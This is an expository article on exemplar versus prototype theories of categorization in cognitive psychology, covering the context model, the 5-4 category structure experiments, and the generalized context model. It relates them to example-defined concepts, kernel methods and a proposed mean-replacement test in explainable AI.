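# Exemplar theories of categorization and concepts defined by example sets in explainable AI

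## Concepts, examples and the question of what is stored

Exemplar theories, a family of theories in cognitive psychology, hold that people categorize things by comparing them with particular remembered examples. To decide whether an unfamiliar animal is a cat, a person compares it with remembered cats and needs no general description of cats. Explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people, also has methods that begin with particular cases. In some, a user conveys an idea by collecting examples of it. Others justify an output by retrieving similar past cases. A method that begins with examples does not necessarily judge new cases by comparing them with those examples, so it is not necessarily an exemplar model.

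Suppose a person wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes when it labels a photograph "zebra". She collects 50 pictures of striped things, such as shirts, awnings, tigers and a barber's pole. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a method that lets her do this long after the network was trained, even if nobody had thought of stripes beforehand. A program then uses the 50 pictures to produce something that can classify a new picture as striped or not.

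The program might keep all 50 pictures and compare each new picture with every one of them. It might instead keep only their average, or only a boundary with striped things on one side and everything else on the other. In AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, the last hidden layer describes each picture with 4,096 numbers. Storing that layer's description of all 50 pictures takes 204,800 numbers. Storing the average takes 4,096, and storing a flat boundary takes 4,097, of which 4,096 give its orientation and one gives its position.

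### Categories, exemplars and prototypes

Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, report broad agreement among cognitive scientists that concepts are representations in the mind and that each one singles out a group of things, its *category*. For example, a person's concept of a zebra picks out the category of actual zebras. Explainable AI uses "concept" more loosely. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) found very different definitions in the literature and sorted them into four types. "Striped" is what they call a symbolic concept, which is an attribute that humans define, such as a colour or a shape.

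An *exemplar* is a stored instance of a category that the categorizer uses individually when judging a new item. A *prototype* is a single summary of a category, usually the average of its members. *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality* (Bloch-Mullins, 2018) illustrates both with a cat named Sylvester. On the prototype theory, a person compares Sylvester with statistical knowledge about cats, such as that they have fur and purr. On the exemplar theory, she compares him with her own cat, the neighbours' cat, and any other cats she has stored. Training data are therefore exemplars only if the categorizer uses them individually to judge new items. If a program fits a boundary to 50 pictures and then deletes them, none of those pictures is an exemplar when the program classifies a 51st, because it uses only the boundary.

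An average loses information that can matter for categorization. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, retell a standard example. Watermelons vary in size far more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between the typical watermelon and the typical basketball is more likely to be a watermelon. Comparing the sphere with the two averages can't give that answer, because it is equally far from both, but comparing it with remembered individuals can, because some of the watermelons were small. Early prototype theorists had already noticed this problem and concluded that memory must hold some information besides the prototype, so the example doesn't refute every prototype theory.

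Machine learning uses the word "prototype" differently. In the survey by Poeta and colleagues, a prototype is a training sample or a part of one, such as the hooked beak from a picture of a parrot. A psychologist would probably call that a stored instance. Zubek and Kuncheva compare the two fields' vocabularies and find that "exemplar" and "prototype" both correspond to "example" or "instance" in machine learning. So a method's name is poor evidence of what the method stores.

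A concept *defined by* examples is not necessarily *represented by* examples. A teacher can use ten drawings to define "triangle", and the pupil may forget every drawing and represent the concept by the rule "a closed figure with three sides". Conversely, someone may learn "sonnet" from a dictionary and, years later, recognize sonnets by their likeness to a few that she knows well. The 50 pictures define "striped" for the program, but they do not by themselves determine how the program represents it.

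### From pictures to points

The program feeds each picture to the network and records the *activation vector*, the list of numbers that one layer produces for that input. It compares these vectors rather than the pictures themselves. It treats each vector as a point in space, so a photograph of a tiger becomes one point with, say, 4,096 coordinates. The *example set* is the set of inputs that the user supplies to define the concept. Here it is the 50 striped pictures, which become 50 points.

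Many methods also need *random comparison examples*, which are inputs drawn without regard to the concept to contrast with the example set, such as images of a kitchen, a dog or a suspension bridge. Some may contain the concept by chance. If the concept is "striped", for instance, the kitchen may have a striped towel in it. The psychology of categories gives a reason to take this second set seriously. Bloch-Mullins discusses cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some property. Among ten cats and ten birds, every furry animal is a cat, so the cue validity of fur for "cat" is 1. If ten dogs replace the birds, it falls to one half, even though the cats are the same.

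Similarity between points also has to be defined, which means choosing how much weight each feature gets. Bloch-Mullins quotes the psychologist Douglas Medin, who observed that a zebra would be more similar to a barber's pole than to a horse if "striped" carried enough weight. The objects themselves don't determine that weight, so in a psychological model the theorist sets it or estimates it from people's responses. In a method that works on activation vectors, much of the weighting comes from the network, because training has already determined which differences between pictures produce large differences between points.

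A *similarity kernel* turns all this into a number. It is a function $k(x, y)$ whose value, as *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009) puts it, quantifies how similar two points are. Usually the value falls as the points move apart. The Gaussian kernel is the most familiar case:

$$k(x, y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Two identical points get the value 1, and distant points get a value near 0. The width $\sigma$ determines what counts as distant. The dot product, $x \cdot y$ (multiply matching coordinates and add the results), is also a kernel in the mathematical sense, but it does not fall with distance. For an example at 1 on a single axis, the dot product is 1 with a new point at 1 and 10 with a new point at 10, so the farther point gets the higher score.

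### The sum over examples

Exemplar models in psychology and a large class of machine-learning methods share one formula. Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2007), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Methods for Categorization*, explained the machine-learning side to psychologists in the hope that its insights could feed back into psychology. The shared form is

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

The total for a new item $x$ is the sum of its similarities to each example $x_i$, with each similarity multiplied by that example's weight $w_i$. A high total means that $x$ belongs to the category. Striped examples would typically get positive weights and comparison examples negative ones. The psychological models use particular kernels and weights in this sum, then convert the totals into response probabilities.

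It looks like a formula for exemplar theory, since every example appears in it by name. But consider the dot product as the kernel, with every weight equal to 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \cdot x = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\Big) \cdot x$$
$$= n\,(\bar{x} \cdot x)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the examples. The individual examples have dropped out. A program that stores all 50 activation vectors and dutifully loops over them gives exactly the same scores as a program that stores their average and the number 50. With unequal weights the sum still collapses to a single vector, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, though this vector is now a weighted total and need not point toward the mean.

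Zubek and Kuncheva hold that, technically, prototype and exemplar theories differ only in the number of points that represent a category. This allows for cases in between. Hart's condensing algorithm of 1968, for instance, starts with an empty store and goes through the training items, adding each one that the current store misclassifies, until a complete pass produces no errors. It tends to keep items near the boundary between categories, so it ends up with many fewer points than the training set contains but many more than one. The number of stored points isn't a sufficient test, though, because under a dot product with equal weights, a single point can give the same result as 50 stored points.

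A prototype rule can also be rewritten as a sum over examples. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, start from a classifier that looks like pure prototype theory. It computes the mean of each of two classes, then assigns a new point $x$ to the class with the nearer mean. They apply it in a *feature space*, which a mapping $\Phi$ reaches from the original space and where a positive definite kernel (the standard type, which includes the Gaussian) equals a dot product. When they substitute the definitions of the means, the rule becomes the average similarity of $x$ to the positive examples, minus its average similarity to the negative ones, plus a constant. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) identifies the same rule as the Parzen window classifier, which in effect places a small bump of similarity on every data point.

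Whether the classifier is a prototype model or an exemplar model depends on the kernel. If $\Phi$ leaves the points where they are, the kernel is the plain dot product and the classifier needs only two ordinary averages. With a Gaussian kernel, the feature-space mean does not summarize the example set, because every member could be recovered from it. Suppose two example sets had the same mean. The squared distance between their means would be zero. This distance has the form $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j)$, where each $c_i$ is the difference between the shares that the two sets give to point $x_i$. Hofmann and colleagues note that the Gaussian kernel is *strictly* positive definite, which means that for distinct points such a sum is zero only when every $c_i$ is zero. The two sets would therefore have to contain the same points in the same proportions.

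### How to tell what a method uses

The algebra suggests a *mean-replacement test*, which replaces the example set with another that has the same mean, keeps everything else fixed (including any comparison examples), and checks whether any output changes. If no such swap changes any output, the method uses only a prototype. The mean must be the ordinary average of the activation vectors, because requiring equal means in a Gaussian kernel's feature space would rule out every swap.

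As a toy example of the test, suppose a layer has a single unit whose activation grows with the width of the stripes in a picture. One user supplies two pictures of medium stripes, with activations 3 and 5. Another supplies a picture of a pinstripe and one of a broad awning stripe, with activations 1 and 7. Both sets have a mean activation of 4. The table gives the sum of similarities for three new pictures, with all weights equal to 1 and a Gaussian width of 1.

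| Activation of the new picture | Dot product, set {3, 5} | Dot product, set {1, 7} | Gaussian, set {3, 5} | Gaussian, set {1, 7} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 1.21 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 56 | 56 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 160 | 160 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The dot-product scores are identical for the two users for any new picture. The Gaussian scores differ sharply, because a picture at 4 is right between one user's medium stripes but in the gap between the other user's pinstripe and awning.

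Real pictures with matching means are hard to find, but an experimenter can change the activation vectors directly, for example by stretching the set away from its mean, which turns {3, 5} into {1, 7}. Some of the new vectors may not correspond to any possible picture, but this doesn't matter because the test concerns the method's arithmetic. A single changed output shows that the method uses more than the mean. Unchanged outputs after one swap are much weaker evidence that it uses only the mean, because another swap might have changed them, so a general claim needs a derivation like the two lines above.

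The test also cannot identify an exemplar model by itself. Suppose a program fits a flat boundary to the 50 pictures and then deletes them. The boundary's position may well depend on a few pictures close to it, in which case a swap can change the outputs even though no pictures are stored when the program classifies a new item. A separate question is therefore whether the computation uses individual examples when a new item arrives. The nearest-neighbour classifier does, because it searches its stored examples for the one most similar to the new item and copies that example's label. But using individual examples is not enough either, because the program that loops over 50 stored vectors also does this, and its result could be computed from their average alone.

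Another question is whether a method is local, meaning that similarity falls off with distance, so that an example mainly affects the judgment of items near it. The bottom row of the table gives the scores for a picture at 20, whose stripes are far broader than any that either user supplied. The dot product gives it the highest score of the three pictures, while the Gaussian gives it a score near zero. A pure prototype method can also be local, since a program can store one average and let similarity decline around it. Determining what a method does with its examples therefore requires all three questions: whether it uses them at the moment of judgment, whether it is local, and how it responds when the examples are replaced by their mean.

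### Whose classification?

Zubek and Kuncheva contrast the role of the model in machine learning and in psychology. In machine learning, the fitted model classifies new data, and researchers check its labels against the true ones. In a psychology experiment, the participants classify the items, and researchers use the model to predict their responses. If 30 of 40 participants put an item in category A, a good model gives A a probability of 0.75, even if the experimenter's answer key has the item in B. Machine learning researchers also sample their examples at random, while psychologists design theirs deliberately. A user's 50 striped pictures fit neither description very well, because she collected whatever she thought of and could find.

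An explanation method involves at least three classifications that someone might want to model. The user classifies pictures as striped or not, the network groups pictures that produce similar activations in the layer and push the output toward "zebra", and a reader who is told that "stripes" mattered assumes that the word covers certain pictures. These classifications can disagree about a single photograph. For example, the user may readily call a pedestrian crossing seen from a low angle striped, even though its activation vector lies far from those of all 50 of her examples. A low score for the crossing is a mistake if the method is supposed to reproduce her judgment, but it may be correct if the method is supposed to describe the network. In the second case, a reader who assumes that "stripes" includes crossings will misunderstand the score.

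## The context model and the experiment that supported it

The classic exemplar model in psychology is the *context model*. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, built it to predict people's classifications from their memories of individual instances alone. They suspected that these memories could explain two findings that seemed to show that people store prototypes. In the experiments behind these findings, participants learned to sort patterns into categories without seeing the central pattern, or prototype, of each category. When later shown the prototype, they classified it about as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had practised on. If several days passed before the test, they also forgot the practised patterns faster than the prototype. The usual explanation was that people store both exemplars and a prototype, and that the exemplars fade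 first.

### How the model turns memories into a choice

Suppose an experimenter draws shapes on cards and codes each card with four digits, for colour, form, size and number, in that order. A 1 means red, triangle, large or single, depending on its position, and a 0 means green, circle, small or double. Then 1110 is a pair of large red triangles, and 1010 is a pair of large red circles.

Each feature $m$ has a mismatch parameter $s_m$ between 0 and 1, which is the similarity of its two values. Yellow and orange would have a higher one than yellow and blue. The similarity of two cards is the product over all features, where a feature contributes 1 if the cards match on it and $s_m$ if they don't:

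$$s(x, y) = \prod_m s_m^{\,d_m(x,y)}$$

Here $d_m$ is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. The probability that a person puts card $x$ in category A is its summed similarity to the stored A cards, divided by its summed similarity to all stored cards:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(x, a)}{\sum_{a \in A} s(x, a) + \sum_{b \in B} s(x, b)}$$

Each sum runs over examples, with the product as its kernel and every weight equal to 1. The formula doesn't require anyone to compare a card with everything in memory. Medin and Schaffer note that a person might use only the first exemplar that comes to mind. If an exemplar's chance of coming to mind first is proportional to its similarity to the card, the probabilities are the same as the formula's.

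Attention to a feature lowers its mismatch parameter, and forgetting raises the parameters. This rise is enough to produce the uneven forgetting. In a six-card example, Medin and Schaffer raised every parameter from 0.1 to 0.4. The model's accuracy fell from 91 to 63 percent on one practised card, but only from 91 to 69 percent on a new card. Accuracy fell more on the practised card because classifying it depends on finding its copy in memory, and higher parameters make that copy harder to tell from similar cards.

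### Why the similarities multiply

The model's name comes from the idea that each feature is part of the context for the others. If someone learns that a blue circle belongs to category A, "blue" is part of the context in which they saw "circle", and changing either feature makes the memory harder to retrieve. Because the model multiplies values across features, one difference can outweigh many similarities. A mannequin resembles a person in most respects, but people don't classify it as one because a mismatch parameter near 0 for being alive makes the product nearly 0.

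The most important consequence for experiments is that one close match counts for more than several middling ones. If every mismatch parameter is $s$, a card that differs from one stored card in one feature and from another in three has a total similarity of $s + s^3$, while a card that differs from both in two features has a total of $2s^2$. Both cards average two mismatches, but the first total is larger by $s(1-s)^2$ whenever $s$ is between 0 and 1. At $s = 0.3$, the totals are 0.327 and 0.18.

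If similarity were just the number of matching features, the two totals would be equal. Medin and Schaffer use the term *independent cue models* for all models that add up evidence feature by feature. These include prototype models and average-distance models, in which people compare a new item with every stored item and choose the category with the smaller average distance. An average-distance model uses every stored exemplar, but a summary of each category would be enough to produce the same predictions, as with the program that loops over 50 vectors with a dot product.

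The context model, by contrast, does not reduce to a prototype under the mean-replacement test. With two features, the example sets {11, 00} and {10, 01} have the same mean, but at $s = 0.3$ a new item 11 has a total similarity of 1.09 to the first set and 0.60 to the second.

### The 5-4 structure

The first experiment that Medin and Schaffer ran used six training cards, and people classified the new cards as the context model predicted. But the design was arguably unfair to the other side. No weighting of the features, added up, could sort all six training cards correctly, so a prototype strategy was bound to fail on some of them. For the next two experiments they used categories that are *linearly separable*, which means that some such weighting does sort every item correctly. Because category A has five members and category B has four, psychologists call this design the 5-4 structure:

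- A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

A person who ignores form can sort all nine cards correctly by majority vote on colour, size and number, because every A card has at least two 1s on those dimensions and every B card has at least two 0s.

The critical comparison is between 1110 and 1010. The table gives their similarity to each stored card when every mismatch parameter is 0.3.

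| Stored card | Mismatches with 1110 | Similarity | Mismatches with 1010 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 (A) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1010 (A) | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1011 (A) | 2 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1101 (A) | 2 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.027 |
| 0111 (A) | 2 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.027 |
| **Sum for A** | | **1.570** | | **1.654** |
| 1100 (B) | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 0110 (B) | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 0001 (B) | 4 | 0.0081 | 3 | 0.027 |
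| 0000 (B) | 3 | 0.027 | 2 | 0.09 |
| **Sum for B** | | **0.635** | | **0.297** |

The probability of an A response is 1.570/2.205 = 0.71 for 1110 and 1.654/1.951 = 0.85 for 1010. The sums for A are nearly equal, so almost all of the difference comes from B, where 1110 has two close neighbours and 1010 has none.

A prototype model predicts the opposite order. The most common values in A form the prototype 1111, and those in B form 0000 if the tie on form is resolved as 0. With the same multiplication and the same 0.3 per mismatch, card 1110 has a similarity of 0.3 to A's prototype and 0.027 to B's, so its probability of an A response is 0.92. Card 1010 has two mismatches with each prototype, so its probability is 0.50. Changing the parameters changes these probabilities but can't make 1010's higher than 1110's, because the two cards differ only in form, and 1010 has the form less typical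 of A. If people ignore form completely, the prototype model predicts 0.77 for both cards.

### What participants did in 1978

In the first test of this structure, 32 paid volunteers aged 17 to 30 sorted the nine cards one at a time and heard after each choice whether they were right. They repeated the set until they completed a run without errors, which 19 of them did, or reached the limit of 16 runs. Medin and Schaffer varied which physical features the digits stood for, so that 1110 was a different card for different people. Another 32 people then learned the same structure with schematic faces that varied in eye height, eye separation, nose length and mouth height. The faces were harder to learn, and only 14 people completed a run without errors, although they had up to 32 attempts.

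| Item | Probability of a correct response at 0.3 | Mean errors, shapes | Mean errors, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 (A) | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 1010 (A) | 0.85 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 1011 (A) | 0.90 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 1101 (A) | 0.74 | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| 0111 (A) | 0.74 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 1100 (B) | 0.62 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| 0110 (B) | 0.62 | 5.2 | 12.9 |
| 0001 (B) | 0.82 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 0000 (B) | 0.88 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

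With the shapes, people made significantly fewer errors on 1010 than on 1110, as the context model predicts. The rest of the column is arguably more impressive, because the model, using a single parameter value and no fitting, ranks the nine cards by difficulty with only 1011 and 0000 out of order.

The results with faces gave the context model weaker support. The difference between the critical items was in the same direction but wasn't significant across all 32 people. It was significant among the 14 who mastered the task, and when they later sorted the faces at speed, all 14 were faster on 1010. They may not be typical, though, because they had all found a strategy that worked.

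After training, participants classified all 16 possible items without feedback. With the shapes, they put 1010 in A 88 percent of the time and 1110 in A 78 percent of the time, but their confidence-weighted ratings of the two items did not differ significantly. With the faces, they put both items in A 97 percent of the time. The critical result of 1978 is therefore mainly about errors during learning.

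With the shapes, participants also put the unseen prototype 1111 in category A 94 percent of the time, compared with an average of 83 percent for the five A cards they had studied. The context model stores no prototype, but with a similarity of 0.3 for each mismatch, it still gives 1111 a 0.86 probability of being put in A, because 1111 is one mismatch away from four A cards and at least two away from every B card. Accurate classification of an unseen prototype is therefore poor evidence that people have stored a prototype.

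### The 1992 extension

*Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules* (Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley, 1992) repeated the design to see how performance develops. Forty Indiana University students learned to classify shapes that varied in size, outline, and the type and density of the lines inside them. They completed four blocks of 63 trials, seeing each training item seven times per block. After each block, they classified all 16 items without feedback.

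During learning, participants classified 1010 more accurately than 1110 in every block, and the overall difference was clearly significant. In the tests without feedback that followed each block, accuracy was higher for 1010 in three of the four. In the remaining test, it was 93 percent for 1110 and 90 percent for 1010. Participants classified the unseen prototype less accurately than those in 1978 had. Averaged over the four tests, they put it in A 83 percent of the time, compared with about 87 percent for the studied A items.

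This result counts against a prototype model, which can't rank any item above the prototype. It doesn't quite fit the 1978 formula either. With one common mismatch parameter, that formula puts 1111 above the average studied A item for every parameter value between 0 and 1. The 1992 version includes a constant for background noise, which pulls responses toward 50 percent, most strongly for items with little total similarity to anything in memory. An unseen item has no exact copy in memory to add to its total. Nosofsky and colleagues acknowledge that exemplar models can predict an advantage for either the prototype or the old items, depending on the similarities in the experiment.

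They also compared how well several models fitted the test data. To represent the prototype view, they used a network that learns a link from each feature value to each category, and they showed that this network is essentially a prototype model. The network's summed squared error was 1.575, while the context model's was 0.350.

Another experiment in the same paper produced evidence against the context model. One feature occurred equally often with a rare category and a common one, but participants who saw only that feature chose the rare category significantly more than half the time. The context model predicts at most half unless it includes a bias toward the rare category, and even with that bias it fit the data worse than competing models. ALCOVE, a network that also stores exemplars, could reproduce the preference. Unlike the context model, it learns from its errors how strongly each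 exemplar counts toward each category. In the sum over examples, it keeps the individual $x_i$ but drops the assumption that all the weights $w_i$ are equal.

### Is the design representative?

The 5-4 categories are poorly differentiated. Two A items differ on average in 2.0 of their four features, and an A item and a B item differ on average in 2.35. With only nine items, many repetitions and so little resemblance within categories, a participant could reasonably decide to memorize the answers. In 1998, Smith and Minda tested whether such conditions favour exemplar models. The exemplar model fitted best even early in learning when the categories were small and poorly differentiated, but the prototype model had the early advantage when they were larger and better differentiated.

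Smith and Minda (2000), in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model*, reanalysed 30 published data sets that used the 5-4 structure and concluded that they do not clearly support exemplar theory. They argued that exemplar models fit these data better only because they reproduce people's advantage on training items, and that other models fit equally well if they can do the same. In their view, a simpler memory process, in which a stored item helps only when the test item matches it exactly, would be enough.

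The calculations support part of this. If the context model loses an item's own stored copy, its probability for 1110 drops from 0.71 to 0.47, and for 1010 from 0.85 to 0.69, so its predictions depend heavily on exact matches. The 1978 data had already suggested the same. When Medin and Schaffer gave the independent cue model an extra parameter for memory of specific items, its rank correlation with the test results for shapes was 0.79, against 0.81 for the context model. In 1992, the feature-link network had no such memory, so its very poor fit is weak evidence about a prototype model that does.

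But exact-match memory can't explain why 1010 is easier than 1110, because participants studied both and should benefit equally on each. Smith and Minda also conclude that an important qualitative result predicted by exemplar theory does not appear across the 30 data sets, and perhaps should not be expected to. They presumably mean the advantage of 1010. This advantage should not be expected every time, because someone who ignores form can't tell the two cards apart, and even the context model then predicts a tie. Form is the one feature that participants can safely ignore. A tie is therefore compatible with both theories, but a reliable advantage for 1010, as in 1992, is evidence against prototype theory even with exact-match memory added.

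The recognition data of 1978 also fit poorly with exact-match memory. During the tests, participants said whether each item was old or new. With the shapes, they called 99 percent of the old cards old, but they also called 87 percent of the new ones old. With the faces, they could not reliably tell old from new. In a further experiment with 11 training cards, Medin and Schaffer found that people were less likely to call a card new when more training cards closely resembled it. For new cards, the rate fell from 38 percent with two such training cards to 24 percent with four. Graded similarity can explain this trend and all-or-none matching cannot, though the finding concerns recognition, not classification.

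Nosofsky (2000), in *Exemplar representation without generalization?*, replied directly to the reanalysis. The central issue, as the title suggests, is generalization. An exemplar memory that responds only to exact matches can't generalize, so something else, such as a prototype, has to handle new items. The context model handles old and new items with one process, in which an old item retrieves its own copy and its neighbours, while a new item retrieves only neighbours. Nosofsky and Johansen (2000), in *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, extended this defence by showing that a single exemplar-similarity model could account for a wide range of findings that other researchers had attributed to prototypes or rules. Those findings therefore don't require a separate prototype system, but this doesn't show that people lack one.

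Evidence from other designs is therefore more useful than another fit to the same nine items. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020) compared how easily people learn linearly separable and inseparable categories. Prototype learners should find the separable ones easier, but the participants learned the inseparable ones more easily. A pure prototype account could not fit the results, even with recent updates. The results did not rule out exemplar models or similarity-based models that learn more elaborate abstractions than a single average.

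## The generalized context model

The context model needs features that either match or don't, but many real differences are matters of degree. Someone who has learned to put a 3-centimetre circle in category A will probably treat a 3.1-centimetre circle much the same way, and a 6-centimetre circle less similarly. In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the context model to dimensions that vary continuously, creating the *generalized context model* (GCM). *On the Interaction Between Exemplar-Based Concepts and a Response Scaling Process* (Navarro, 2006) separates the GCM's assumptions into four levels: how memory represents items, how similar two items are, how similar an item is to a whole category, and how a person then decides.

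### From distance to choice

The GCM represents each item as a point in a psychological space, with axes such as size and angle. The distance between two items is

$$d(x, y) = \Big(\sum_m w_m\,|x_m - y_m|^r\Big)^{1/r}$$

$w_m$ is the *attention weight* of dimension $m$. The weights sum to 1, so a person who attends more to size must attend less to something else. Attention stretches the space along one axis and shrinks it along the others. The exponent $r$ sets the kind of distance. Setting $r = 1$ gives city-block distance, which is the sum of the differences on each dimension, and $r = 2$ gives straight-line distance. Researchers usually choose city-block distance for dimensions that people can easily attend to separately, such as size and angle, and straight-line distance for dimensions that people perceive together, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour.

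Similarity falls exponentially with distance:

$$s(x, y) = e^{-c\,d(x, y)}$$

The *sensitivity parameter* $c$ determines how fast similarity falls with distance. At a distance of 1, similarity is 0.37 if $c = 1$ and 0.007 if $c = 5$. The exponential shape comes from Roger Shepard, who in 1987 found it in many datasets on how people and animals generalize. He also explained why it should hold, in an argument that Navarro summarizes. Suppose an animal learns that one berry is edible. Some region of the psychological space around that berry contains other edible things, but the animal doesn't know how large the region is. The probability that another berry falls inside the region then declines exponentially with its distance from the first. Some versions of the GCM use the squared distance instead, which makes the similarity kernel Gaussian.

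As in the context model, an item's similarity to a category is a sum over the stored exemplars:

$$f_A(x) = \sum_{a \in A} s(x, a)$$

The choice rule is also the context model's, except for an exponent:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{f_A(x)^\gamma}{f_A(x)^\gamma + f_B(x)^\gamma}$$

Ashby and Maddox added the *response-scaling exponent* $\gamma$ to the 1986 model in 1993. With $\gamma = 1$, a person whose summed similarities favour A by three to one chooses A on three trials out of four. As $\gamma$ grows, the person chooses the favoured category more consistently.

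The context model is a special case. If every feature is 0 or 1, with $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, then a mismatch adds $w_m$ to the distance and a match adds nothing. Adding distances inside an exponential multiplies similarities outside it:

$$e^{-c \sum_m w_m d_m} = \prod_m \big(e^{-c\,w_m}\big)^{d_m}$$

This is Medin and Schaffer's product rule with the mismatch parameter $s_m = e^{-c\,w_m}$. With four equally weighted features ($w_m = 0.25$), a mismatch parameter of 0.3 corresponds to $c \approx 4.8$. In the context model, attention and forgetting both act on the mismatch parameters. The generalized context model gives them separate parameters, so attention to a feature raises its $w_m$, while forgetting lowers $c$.

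### An example with two dimensions

Suppose a person has learned two items in category A, at (1, 1) and (1, 3), and two in category B, at (3, 1) and (3, 3), where the first coordinate is size and the second is angle. A new item appears at (1.8, 1). The table uses city-block distance and $c = 5$, first with equal attention to both dimensions and then with weights of 0.9 for size and 0.1 for angle.

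| Stored item | Distance, equal attention | Similarity | Distance, 0.9 and 0.1 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at (1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.1353 | 0.72 | 0.0273 |
| A at (1, 3) | 1.40 | 0.0009 | 0.92 | 0.0101 |
| B at (3, 1) | 0.60 | 0.0498 | 1.08 | 0.0045 |
| B at (3, 3) | 1.60 | 0.0003 | 1.28 | 0.0017 |
| **P(A)** | | **0.73** | | **0.86** |

Angle doesn't help predict the category here, because each category has one item at 1 and one at 3. Shifting attention to size therefore makes the person more accurate. The new item becomes less similar to its nearest neighbour, but its similarity to the B items falls by a larger factor than its similarity to the A items. The probability of choosing A would be 0.88 with full attention to size and 0.50 with full attention to angle.

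This example can't support exemplar theory, however well its probabilities matched someone's responses. Replacing each category with its average, (1, 2) for A and (3, 2) for B, and applying the same similarity function gives exactly the same probabilities, 0.73 and 0.86.

### When the model turns into a prototype model

The sets {1, 7} and {3, 5} from the striped-pictures example can serve as categories A and B. Both have a mean of 4, so a prototype model with equal sensitivity for both categories gives every item a 0.5 probability of being put in A. The Gaussian version of the GCM with $c = 1$ gives an item at 7 a probability of 0.98 and an item at 4 a probability of 0.0003.

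With $c = 0.001$, both probabilities are 0.498. At such a low sensitivity, $e^{-cd^2}$ is very nearly $1 - cd^2$, so the sum over exemplars depends only on the average squared distance to them. That average has a simple form. For equal attention weights (unequal ones only rescale the axes),

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \|x - a_i\|^2 = \|x - \bar{a}\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|a_i - \bar{a}\|^2$$

The last term is the category's scatter, which is the same for every new item. The model then uses only each category's mean and one number for its scatter. The scatter puts the more spread-out category at a slight disadvantage, so the result is 0.498 instead of 0.5.

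This limit can still matter for fitting data, because the response-scaling exponent $\gamma$ can move probabilities that would otherwise all be near 0.5 closer to 0 or 1. Suppose the categories are equally large, and let $c$ shrink while $\gamma$ grows, with their product $\kappa = \gamma c$ held fixed. Then $f_A^\gamma$ becomes proportional to $e^{-\kappa \bar{D}_A}$, where $\bar{D}_A$ is the average squared distance to the A items. This gives the choice rule of a prototype model with sensitivity $\kappa$, apart from the constant for scatter.

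When $c$ is very low, the GCM is almost equivalent to a prototype model. A good fit therefore supports exemplar theory only if the fitted $c$ is high enough for individual exemplars to matter. For example, in the 5-4 structure with equal attention weights, the predicted advantage of 1010 over 1110 reverses when $c$ falls below about 0.7.

### From naming to sorting

The GCM grew out of research on *identification* tasks, in which people learn a unique name for each stimulus and confuse similar stimuli more often than dissimilar ones. Shepard had modelled these confusions in 1957 with the same components: points in a space, similarity that falls exponentially with distance, and a choice rule that divides the similarity to one stimulus by the total similarity to all of them.

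The *mapping hypothesis* is the simplest way to connect this to categorization. It treats categorization as identification with shared labels. Suppose someone names an A item correctly on 60 percent of trials, mistakes it for another A item on 25 percent, and mistakes it for a B item on 15 percent. Mistaking it for another A item still gives the right category, so the hypothesis predicts 85 percent correct categorization.

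Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins tested it in 1961 with stimuli that varied on separable dimensions, and its predictions were poor. Shepard and Chang had more success in 1963 with integral dimensions. One possible explanation for the poor predictions was that categorization involves something beyond rote learning, such as forming a prototype. Another, suggested by Shepard and his colleagues, was that people might use the same memories in both tasks but attend to different dimensions. For example, if stimuli vary in size and angle, people must attend to both to name each stimulus, but only to size to sort them into large and small.

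In 1986, Nosofsky put this explanation into a formula. In his experiment, two people identified and categorized the same 16 semicircles, which combined four sizes with four angles of a radial line. They learned several ways of dividing the stimuli into two categories. Nosofsky used their identification errors to place the stimuli in a two-dimensional psychological space. This takes 32 coordinates, whereas a full table of confusions between stimuli has 256 entries. He then used the same space to predict how each person would categorize the stimuli.

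The GCM predicted categorization better than the mapping hypothesis did, but only because he allowed the attention weights to differ between the identification and categorization tasks. With the identification weights carried over unchanged, the GCM at $\gamma = 1$ is the mapping hypothesis. Letting the weights change would be suspicious if the theory gave no reason to expect particular weights, but the structure of the categories determines which weights would make a person most accurate. The experiment gave some support to the idea that people shift their attention toward those weights, and predicting this shift is a much more demanding test than fitting the data well. Still, the data came from only two people, and they may have memorized the small set of repeated stimuli, which is also a concern with the 5-4 cards.

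### ALCOVE and items far from every exemplar

John Kruschke based ALCOVE, the exemplar network that learns from its errors, on the GCM in 1992. It has one unit for each exemplar, and the unit's activation is the exemplar's similarity to the current item. Each category has an output unit that adds these activations up:

$$f_A(x) = \sum_i v_{Ai}\,k(x_i, x)$$

The exemplar weight $v_{Ai}$ is the strength of the link from exemplar $i$ to category A. ALCOVE also learns the attention weights inside the kernel.

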